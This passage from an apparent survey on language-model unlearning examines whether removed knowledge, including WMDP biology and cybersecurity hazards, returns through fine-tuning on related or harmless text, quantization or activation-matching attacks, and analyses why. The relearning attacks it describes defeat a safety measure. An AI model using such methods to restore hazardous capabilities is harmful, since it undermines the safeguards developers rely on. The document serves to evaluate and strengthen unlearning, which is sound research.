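The invented birthdays gave a different result in the main experiment, where Deeb and Roger did not restrict learning and unlearning to separate layers. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate under 35% is hardly better than the control's score.

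Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which would be easy to reverse. They warn that tests on facts added this way may exaggerate how well unlearning lasts. The warning applies to TOFU and similar benchmarks, which use invented authors and facts that the model must first be taught. But the comparison relies on one artificial data set, and the difference appeared with only two of the three methods.

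The result was also sensitive to a small mistake in the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the unlearned birthdays. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training disappeared.

### Relearning from harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on text that does not contain an unlearned fact can bring the fact back. They called this benign relearning. Their relearn sets could include closely related material but not the answers.

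For TOFU, researchers picked one book by each of ten invented authors and removed every item that mentioned its title. They then retrained an unlearned model on some of the remaining items and checked whether it could name the missing book. For Harry Potter, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" and asked questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. In both experiments, models that had undergone light unlearning recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases, but recovery became harder as the unlearning went further.

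So facts taught by fine-tuning can also return, at least when the model relearns other facts about the same invented author. The birthdays were not connected in this way.

A second Harry Potter experiment tested recall of exact wording. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize part of a novel, made it unlearn the text, and gave it the first half of fifteen 80-word passages. Retraining on general facts about the main characters brought the model's continuations much closer to the originals, especially when the text had been unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. The result is hard to explain as new learning, because the retraining data contained no text from the novel and general facts about a character can't teach a model the exact words of a passage.

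Hu and colleagues tested for unlearned hazardous knowledge by retraining models on general public text that did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 then graded the models' written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The table gives average grades for Zephyr-7B, which scored 5.92 before unlearning. The unlearning changed only a low-rank adapter in these runs.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
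|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Hu and colleagues found that unlearning through an adapter is easier to reverse, but changing all the weights did not prevent recovery either. When they reversed unlearning done by gradient ascent on all the weights, the average grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2. The grades measure how relevant an answer is, and an unlearned model may write garbled text, so some of the rise could come from fluent sentences rather than correct facts.

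An experiment with lists of first names suggests why retraining on related text can bring back unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony" and tested whether it would add "Mark". After the longest retraining, it completed the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 97% of tests for five occurrences, in 23% for three and in none for one. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them.

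Retraining on less closely related text brought the pair back less often. It returned in 20% of tests after retraining on English women's names, in 9% after retraining on gibberish, and in none without retraining. What counts as related is still disputed, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of the recovery to similar syntax rather than a shared topic.

### Speed, probes and compression

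A simpler test measures how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the knowledge back. Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still there, but Deeb and Roger point out that there is usually no baseline showing how fast a model that never learned the material would learn it. An oracle model can provide that baseline, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean.

A method can also slow relearning without removing any knowledge. In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues published a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model treated this way, using a wide enough range of training settings, its accuracy on held-out questions rose to the level the original model reached.

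Probes test for knowledge without fine-tuning the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read an answer from a model's activations. It can miss knowledge that is in the weights but never reaches the activations, for instance because unlearning has disrupted the signals that would normally retrieve it. This seems to have happened with RMU. Li and colleagues found that probes could not recover the answers, but Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy on held-out questions by retraining the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

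*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. It tested a related unlearning method with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into word predictions. One variant of the method hid the answers from the lens at every layer, but fine-tuning on a small amount of related text restored the knowledge completely. Failing to find knowledge with a probe is therefore weak evidence that it was removed. Finding it is stronger evidence that it remains, provided a control rules out that the probe's classifier learned the answers from its own training data.

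Compressing a model's weights can test for unlearned knowledge without re-teaching it, because compression adds no new data. Quantization compresses the weights by rounding each one to the nearest of a limited set of values, which take fewer bits to store. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that quantization can undo unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this for evenly spaced values a distance $\Delta$ apart. If unlearning moves a weight by a distance $\delta$ smaller than $\Delta$, the old and new weights round to the same value with probability $1 - \delta/\Delta$, assuming the old weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries.

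*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that gradient-based unlearning moves a typical weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about $10^{-6}$, while the values in a common 4-bit format are about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ apart, so about 99.9% of the weights would round to the same value as before unlearning. After 4-bit compression, some knowledge returned for every gradient-based method tested, but scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07. The compressed unlearned model still differs slightly from the compressed original, because the few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a whole step, hundreds of times further than unlearning had moved them.

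A model can pass the rounding test simply because unlearning changed its weights more. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effect survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, although the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. This result is useful to developers who expect users to compress the model, but it does not show that the effect would survive fine-tuning, which can reverse large weight changes as well as small ones.

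### Results on newer models

The 88% figure comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since repeated the held-out test on other models. Xiao and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with smaller, filtered sets of WMDP questions and with the historical years. They compared RMU with a combination of newer techniques, which changes parts of the model's representations that fine-tuning restores more slowly. They averaged the probability the model gave to each correct answer, shown here in percent, rather than counting correct answers.

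| Facts | Original model | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after retraining | Newer combination, before | Newer combination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Historical years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

After RMU, retraining restored the score to about 95% of its original level for cybersecurity, 94% for the years and 78% for biology, so Deeb and Roger's finding largely holds. With the newer combination, scores stayed close to chance. A fifth of the biology set is only about 29 questions, so small differences in biology scores mean little, but the gap between 49.8 and 26.4 is large. Xiao and colleagues also reported that one of these techniques reduced recovery on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B.

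*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B that scored 0% on the forget set. After the models were retrained on a small part of that set, their accuracy on the remaining facts exceeded 60% in the worst case. Retraining on ordinary instruction data also restored some facts in most of the models.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on unlearned versions of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Zephyr-7B. Sixteen of these versions regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. On three of the models, the methods that had scored best before the attack also let the most accuracy return. A method chosen by its score before relearning could therefore be one of the least durable.

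Other recent work varies the questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions with multi-hop ones, which require combining several facts, such as asking for the birthplace of a book's author without naming the author. For five unlearning methods, recovery was higher on the multi-hop questions in most of the models. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) adds indirect and reversed questions, and every method it compared appeared to have removed less knowledge than an older evaluation had suggested. The paper's own method did well on these questions with Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 3B. Those scores come from questioning the models, so they don't measure what fine-tuning would bring back.

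### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the relearn set was unsuitable. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning on unrelated data did not restore the knowledge, while fine-tuning on related data restored it fully. A test with only the unrelated data would have made the unlearning look robust.

Deeb and Roger accept that their test could also miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not uncover the rest. Free-lunch learning similarly depends on overlap between items.

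Sometimes the model is too damaged to answer. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three versions of Llama-3.1-8B had lost their general abilities, and relearning raised their scores on the forgotten subject by at most 1.2 percentage points. Relearning can also raise the score by repairing the model as a whole. Gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that it scored 26% on general questions. Relearning raised that to 55% and raised the score on the forgotten subject by 17 points. Much of the 17-point gain came from this repair, so a relearning test has to include unrelated subjects too.

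The result can even depend on how researchers score the answer. They can score a multiple-choice question by the probability of the letter or of the answer's text. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to restore WMDP biology scores to the original level when they scored by letter, but not when they scored by text, particularly after NPO. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that retraining after RMU restored performance on multiple-choice questions, but they could not get the model to complete sentences about the same material. Either the model had recovered only part of the knowledge, or the multiple-choice scores overstated its knowledge.

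Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, ran the same fine-tuning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. The attack usually reversed any unlearning that happened after retain-set performance had worsened by 0.1%, but earlier unlearning lasted. The earlier unlearning may have removed the knowledge, or it may have made changes that fine-tuning reverses only slowly, which is how Xiao and colleagues explain CIR's success. If they are right, a longer attack might still recover the knowledge.

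When a stronger attack fails to recover knowledge, that is better evidence that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues trained unlearned models to reproduce the original model's internal activations on one part of the forget set, then tested them on the rest. Accuracy returned almost to the original level in models unlearned with gradient ascent, but much less in those unlearned with the newer combination of techniques. The attack requires the original model, which still has the knowledge, so it is useful mainly as a test.

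The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the choice of test can also change which unlearning method looks best. Ren and colleagues conclude that no experiment can yet conclusively verify that knowledge has been removed from a large model.

Two controls can make a failed recovery more informative. The first is a model known to hide the facts, like Deeb and Roger's model with the birthdays in its first half. If the attack can't recover the facts from that model, its failure on other models is weak evidence of removal. The second is a model that never learned the facts, which shows how much the attack itself teaches. If the attack recovers the facts from the first model and teaches the second little, and the unlearned model still scores no better than the second, removal is a reasonable explanation, though the knowledge could still be hidden in some other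 way.

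## What unlearning changes inside the network and how fine-tuning reverses it

A study of ordinary forgetting gives the most detailed account of how a network can hold facts it fails to produce. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned models only on new facts and tracked how well the models recalled old ones. In some runs, recall of the old facts collapsed, returned as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

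### Recall that collapses and returns

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer with no MLP layers on facts about 4,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, the researchers split the possible answers at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B only from the second. Once the model had learned all these facts, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

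When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly. When they all came from group B's half, recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps and then partly recovered, while recall of group B fell little at first. Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts. For example, if someone in group A was born in Boston, the model would now name a city from B's half but still rank Boston above the other cities in A's half.

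A similar transformer with MLP layers fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. The turning point depended on how much the model had learned. In the attention-only model, the turning point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but by then the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts.

### The shared shift

Palit and colleagues then built a minimal network that behaves in the same way. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key for fact $i$ is

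$$x_i = \sqrt{a}\,u + \sqrt{1-a}\,e_i.$$

The unit vector $u$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is a random unit vector that belongs to fact $i$ alone, and $a$ sets how much the keys have in common. Any two keys overlap by about $a$. The network turns a key into a hidden state $h_i$, and the hidden state into a probability for each answer:

$$h_i = W_1 x_i, \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}\big(W_2\,\text{RMS}(h_i)\big).$$

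With 32 possible answers, 128 facts in each group and $a = 0.5$, recall of group A fell to 17% and then recovered to about 55%. When the keys had less in common, or when the new answers came from both halves, recall only declined gradually. Without normalization, recall collapsed and did not recover.

The collapse follows from the way gradient descent changes $W_1$. Training on a new fact $b$ moves its hidden state against its error $\delta_b$, and moves every other hidden state the same way in proportion to the overlap between the keys. An old fact's hidden state therefore changes at the rate

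$$\dot h_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (x_b \cdot x_i)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -a\,\bar\delta,$$

where $n$ is the number of new facts and $\bar\delta$ is their average error. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. This is the shared shift.

The shift is large only if the errors push in the same direction. At the start, the network spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves, but all the correct answers are in one half, so every error pushes toward that half. If the correct answers are in both halves, these pushes mostly cancel.

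The network learns the individual new facts much more slowly. A fact's own error reaches its hidden state with a weight of only $1/n$ (1/128 here), while the part the errors share reaches every hidden state with a weight of 0.5. The old facts' positions relative to one another also change slowly, so the information that distinguishes them remains after the collapse.

### Why normalization withdraws the shift

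Normalization fixes the length of every hidden state, so the individual part, which identifies the fact, shrinks as the shift grows. Let $s$ be the length of the shift and $\sigma$ the length of the individual part.

Palit and colleagues derived an approximate equation for the growth of the shift:

$$\dot s = a\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

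Here $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the network's current guesses, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. At first the individual parts strongly favour wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. A bigger shift helps at this stage because it outweighs the wrong answers.

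Once the network has learned the new facts individually, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive, and the shift starts to mask correct answers. Training then reduces the shift. The old keys contain the same component $u$, so the shift shrinks for the old facts too, and the network can recall many of them again. Without normalization, the equation is $\dot s = a\,\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. The shift stops growing once the guesses have moved to the right half, but no term reduces it.

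Recovery is incomplete partly because the pull on the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear. The output weights $W_2$ also keep some of the bias toward the new answers, and freezing them during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%. Each old hidden state also drifts a little in its own direction, depending on which new keys resemble its key. Normalization does not undo this drift, which causes the slow erosion. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact.

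### Removing one direction

If a shared shift hides the old facts, removing it should restore them without any training. In the minimal network, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the change in $W_1$ that acts on $u$. Doing this when recall was lowest raised it from 17% to 100%. Doing it after about 1,000 steps raised recall only from 55% to 91%, because erosion had set in. In the transformer with MLP layers, they subtracted the average change in the output scores across the old facts. This raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%.

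They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion weights, on facts it knew from pretraining. They removed the top singular direction from the change in each weight matrix. This direction is the rank-one matrix that accounts for more of the change than any other. They used it because the old facts come up in many kinds of prompt, so there was no single average to subtract. As a control, they removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size. The new facts were about invented people in some runs and real products in others. The table shows recall in percent. Recall of the old facts was 87% before fine-tuning.

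| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

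The top direction made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing it also lowered the model's recall of the new facts, so the edit might simply have undone part of the fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with an unedited model from earlier in training, when both recalled 34% of the new product facts. The edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, and the unedited model recalled 73%.

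With the real products, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself. The researchers think this is because the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't remove it. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differ in other ways. Still, the results with the top direction removed show that most of the lost recall of old facts in the product run came from a shift that training would have left in place.

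The shift came mainly from weights that add content to the residual stream. In the attention-only model, restoring the VO weights to their earlier values removed 84% of the shift, and restoring QK removed 11%. In the model with MLP layers, restoring VO removed 47%, restoring MLP removed 46%, and restoring QK removed 3%. This could help explain why Peng and colleagues found that training VO makes a model lose more of its old knowledge than training QK does.

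### From forgetting to unlearning

Palit and colleagues studied models that were learning something new, so applying their explanation to deliberate unlearning is an inference. It is reasonable because gradient ascent also adds up errors from many related texts, and whatever those errors have in common should accumulate fastest. RMU even pushes the activations of every forget text toward the same vector. But unlearning does not usually teach the model new facts that would lead training to undo the shift, so the old facts would stay hidden until someone fine-tuned the model.

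One of their experiments resembles relearning. They included 16 of the 128 old facts in every batch of fine-tuning on new ones. Recall of the other old facts then fell to 50% at its lowest, instead of 17%, because training on the 16 counteracted the shift that affected all the old facts. Final recall rose only from 54% to 62%, since rehearsing some facts does little to prevent the erosion of others. But the 16 facts were rehearsed throughout fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that a few facts can limit a shift, while relearning has to reverse one that has already happened.

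A linear example, which is not from their paper, illustrates how strong that reversal could be. It uses the same keys, but with $u$ and all the $e_i$ exactly at right angles to each other, so that any two keys overlap by exactly $a$. The network's output for item $i$ is $w \cdot x_i$. If unlearning adds $c\,u$ to the correct weights, every output is wrong by $c\sqrt{a}$.

Relearning $k$ items moves the weights along those items' keys, by the same amount $m$ along each. This changes the output for a relearned item by $m(1 + (k-1)a)$, which must equal $c\sqrt{a}$ to correct it. An item outside the relearn set overlaps with each of the $k$ keys by $a$, so its output changes by $mka$. The fraction of its error that relearning corrects is therefore

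$$f = \frac{ka}{ka + 1 - a},$$

which leaves $(1-f)^2$ of its squared error. If unlearning had been random noise, relearning the same items would remove a share $af$ of the expected squared error. For $a = 0.2$ the results are:

| Items relearned | Error removed on other items after a shared shift | Error removed on other items after random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 67% | 9% |
| 10 | 92% | 14% |
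| 100 | 99.9% | 19% |

Because $f$ does not depend on the number of weights, a shared shift is as easy to reverse in a large network as in a small one. Even with a slight overlap of $a = 0.01$, relearning 628 facts (the number in each of Deeb and Roger's retraining sets) would remove 98% of the error on the others. Recovery after random noise also depends on the overlap, but at this value it could never exceed 1%.

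Relearning other items, however many, would not repair damage along $e_j$, the direction that only item $j$ uses. Real facts share many components to different degrees, and a transformer isn't linear, so the example shows only that a shared shift would be enough to produce strong recovery of held-out items. Whether unlearning produces such a shift depends on what it changes inside a language model.

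### Directions that fine-tuning repairs slowly

Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes activations along their dominant principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and that relearning easily reverses these changes. They reasoned that unlearning would last longer if it acted on the minor components, so they designed minor component unlearning (MCU).

MCU changes the unlearning loss. Before computing it, MCU removes the dominant part of each activation $h$:

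$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation on the forget set, and the other $v_k$ are the top principal components. Xiao and colleagues mainly combined MCU with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP outputs on forget texts to stop pointing in their original direction. MCU makes the loss compare only the parts of the old and new outputs that remain after the subtraction.

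They also used CIR, which removes common directions from the gradients before each unlearning step. The table shows scores on held-out facts after retraining on other facts from the same set. Guessing would score about 25.

| Facts | MLP Breaking | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Historical years | 51.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

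MCU alone helped only a little here, and CIR provided most of the combination's benefit. One possible reason is that MCU removes shared directions only from the error signal at the layer where it acts. A weight change is the product of that signal and an incoming activation, and the incoming activations still have much in common, so a change made for one text still affects the others.

The best evidence that dominant directions matter comes from a control experiment in which Xiao and colleagues kept MLP Breaking and CIR the same but varied which directions they removed from the loss. After retraining, the cybersecurity score was 31.6 when they removed the top 32 directions, 36.9 when they removed the next 32, and 37.6 when they removed 32 random ones. On biology, where they removed eight directions at a time, the scores were 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7 in the same order. Removing the next-ranked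 or random directions was no better than using CIR alone.

The paper also reports that cybersecurity scores rose 5.7 points during retraining for the top directions, compared with about 17.5 for the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the control models started at just under 20, which is below chance, and part of their rise only brought them back to chance. The scores after retraining are a fairer comparison. They show an advantage for the top directions of five or six points on cybersecurity and about three on a very small set of biology questions.

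The average activation plays a role similar to $u$ in the minimal network because all the forget texts share it. When Xiao and colleagues did not treat it separately, the biology score after retraining rose from 26.4 to 35.4, which was worse than without MCU. This change made almost no difference to the cybersecurity score. The biology result fits the idea of a shared shift, but it needs a larger test.

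Xiao and colleagues' formula for recovery implies that a long enough attack would restore the minor components too. They argue that this would not happen in practice, because different relearning texts push these components in different directions and the pushes cancel out. Their argument assumes that the minor components hold details specific to individual texts.

### How far the representations drift

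Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* whether the size of the internal change predicts recovery. They classified unlearning by whether relearning can reverse it and whether it also damages knowledge the model should keep. The ideal is to permanently remove only the target knowledge, which they found very hard to achieve.

In one set of experiments, researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 consecutive requests. They then fine-tuned it on everything it had unlearned. To measure drift, they averaged each layer's activations and calculated how far that average had moved along the original model's top two principal components. The table gives accuracy in percent. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

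| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | Forget-set accuracy, relearned | Retain-set accuracy, unlearned | Retain-set accuracy, relearned | Drift, unlearned | Drift, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133 | 105 |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined after unlearning, but its representations had drifted only modestly and relearning repaired it. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can greatly alter a model's answers while leaving most of its internal features intact. Changes in many layers can also compound. At the highest rate, the drift was more than ten times as large, and neither accuracy recovered.

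Drift predicted whether the model could be repaired, but a model that can't be repaired hasn't necessarily lost the target knowledge in particular. At the highest learning rate, for example, the model had lost nearly everything. Relearning also used the forget set itself, so a high score afterwards could come from learning the material again. At the lower learning rates, relearning even raised forget-set accuracy slightly above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's representations, but direct training on the tested material is a simpler explanation.

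Xu and colleagues came closer to the ideal with a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retain data raised it only to 46.9%. In another run, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". Unlearning also lowered retain-set accuracy by 10 to 14 points, a substantial loss.

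The drift in the first of these runs was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the middle row of the table, where accuracy recovered completely. The two runs used different methods and different relearn sets, and only the model that recovered had trained on the forget set again. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed relearning procedure, so it does not cover a comparison between these two runs.

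Their measure also covers only the top two components. According to Xiao and colleagues, these are among the easiest to restore, so a very large drift in them probably indicates general damage. A small drift doesn't rule out changes in the minor components.

### How far the weights move

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because they are small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 11 million weights on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can recognize a typical airplane without having trained on that picture. An oracle model trained without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly.

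Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on those pictures to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the oracle stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. The unlearned networks could not have learned the missing labels from the retain set, so they must have kept information about the forgotten pictures.

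The oracle's steady score is evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning may have made the networks more likely to answer "airplane" in general, because the retain set still contained 4,500 other airplanes. So is a second experiment, in which the 500 forgotten pictures came from all ten classes. Several methods again allowed almost complete recovery, while the oracle's accuracy stayed very low. Recovery was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the network had never trained on. Fine-tuning on the old training data seems to help restore the old solution, much as relearning did in Hinton and Plaut's network.

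They compared the methods by how far the weights had moved, using the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the original and unlearned weights. They also tested linear connectivity by mixing the two sets of weights,

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{original}} + t\,W_{\text{unlearned}},$$

and measuring accuracy as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, fine-tuning may have an easy route back. The methods most vulnerable to relearning had moved the weights only a short way, and accuracy stayed high between the two models. For the oracle and the more resistant methods, accuracy dropped sharply in between.

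Siddiqui and colleagues used this result to design three methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the network on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) trains the network to do badly at the midpoint between the original and new weights.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT was less effective, even though it produced the largest drop in accuracy between the two models. It had moved the weights relatively little, so Siddiqui and colleagues preferred to predict resistance to relearning from how far the weights move.

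The most resistant methods were also the least accurate on new pictures. The ranking also varied with the network and the dataset. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable in a network about twice the size, for which the researchers had not adjusted the method's settings, while CBFT resisted well on a harder set of pictures with 100 classes.

Moving the weights a long way can't be enough on its own to keep unlearned knowledge from coming back, because doubling the weights just before a normalization layer moves them far without changing any output. Weight Distortion may work because its noise points in every direction. In the linear example, relearning ten items repaired 92% of a shared shift but only 14% of random noise. Similarly, fine-tuning on the retain set could restore what pictures have in common without restoring the memory of one unusual airplane.

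### The wording of the relearn set

If unlearning mostly changes what the forgotten items have in common, the fine-tuning data that best restores them should have it in common too. Earlier work suggested that this shared feature was topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that sentence structure matters more, and that the earlier comparisons gave on-topic data more training steps. When all the data got the same number of steps and was compared by its best score during training, on-topic data lost most of its advantage. Meaningless Latin filler text restored unlearned Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

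The main experiment used Llama-2-7B and the invented authors in TOFU. After the model had unlearned ten authors, the researchers used two relearn sets to try to make it give those authors' full names again. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, so its answers had the same sentence structure as the unlearned ones.

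With all three unlearning methods, fine-tuning on questions about different authors restored the missing names more effectively than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates, while those about the same authors brought back none, even though some of them contained the names.

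The researchers found a likely reason by measuring the loss separately on the fixed wording of an answer ("The full name of the author is") and on the name itself. Unlearning had raised the loss much more on the fixed wording, which recurs across the forget set, than on the names. Training on other authors' answers made the wording likely again, and the names returned with it. This training also changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

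As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many different ways before unlearning, so that no single pattern could absorb most of the change. The loss then rose about equally on the wording and on the names. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the relearn set about different authors no longer brought any names back. Unlearning also did less harm to the model's knowledge of the retained authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

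However, the relearn set kept its original phrasing, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker also varied the wording. The model learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining. The measure of sentence structure is also crude. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, and by that count Latin filler is about as similar to the Harry Potter questions as English prose about Harry Potter is. The filler result may therefore reflect general repair of the model more than shared syntax.

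Similar syntax can't explain all the recovery of held-out knowledge. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, yet most of the knowledge returned. Their retraining and test questions did share a format, which may have helped.

### Direction, distance and cause

The shared shift, the dominant components and the fixed wording could all be descriptions of the same process, in which unlearning has its largest effect on what related texts have in common, and training on other texts that share it reverses that effect. In Palit and colleagues' data, the common element was partly syntax, because every fact about an attribute used the same small set of sentence patterns. In terms of the linear example, varying the wording of the forget set would lower $a$.

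In the linear example, the share of the error that relearning removes does not depend on $c$, the length of the shift, so pushing ten times as far in the same direction would not make unlearning more durable. Accounts based on distance predict that it would. Xiao and colleagues' results also favour direction over distance as the explanation. On cybersecurity, RMU raised the loss on general text by 21%, but the forgotten knowledge returned almost completely. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU raised that loss by only 0.1%, and much less knowledge returned. The loss on general text is an indirect measure of how far the weights moved, but these results show that unlearning can resist relearning without a large disturbance to the whole model.

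Distance could still predict durability among methods that don't control direction, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison. A large, undirected change probably includes some directions that fine-tuning repairs slowly, but it also damages knowledge the model should keep. This would explain why their most resistant networks were also the least accurate.

The studies differ in how well they establish a cause. Palit and colleagues ran the strongest test of a mechanism, but they studied ordinary forgetting rather than unlearning. Removing one direction restored old facts without any training, while removing a random one did nothing. Xu and colleagues showed only a correlation between drift and recovery, because a higher learning rate increases both the drift and the general damage. Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately increased distance, but adding noise or rewarding distance also changes much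 else. Xiao and colleagues changed only which directions the unlearning loss ignored, which gives good causal evidence about unlearning itself, though the effect was modest. Rewriting the forget set was also a direct intervention, but it was tested on one artificial benchmark.

Anyone who has the original weights could apply Palit and colleagues' test to an unlearned model. They would remove the top direction from the change that unlearning made to each weight matrix, and compare the result with removing a random direction of the same size. If the forgotten facts came back, the rest of the change had done little to remove them. If they did not, the facts might be gone, or the change that hides them might be spread across several directions.

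## Whether edits and late training survive further fine-tuning

Unlearning changes the weights through many gradient steps, so it is hard to predict what information it will leave behind. Because editing methods compute their change from a formula, researchers can work out exactly what an edit does to the matrix it alters, but they need experiments to find out whether the edit survives further training.

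### Writing a new answer into one matrix

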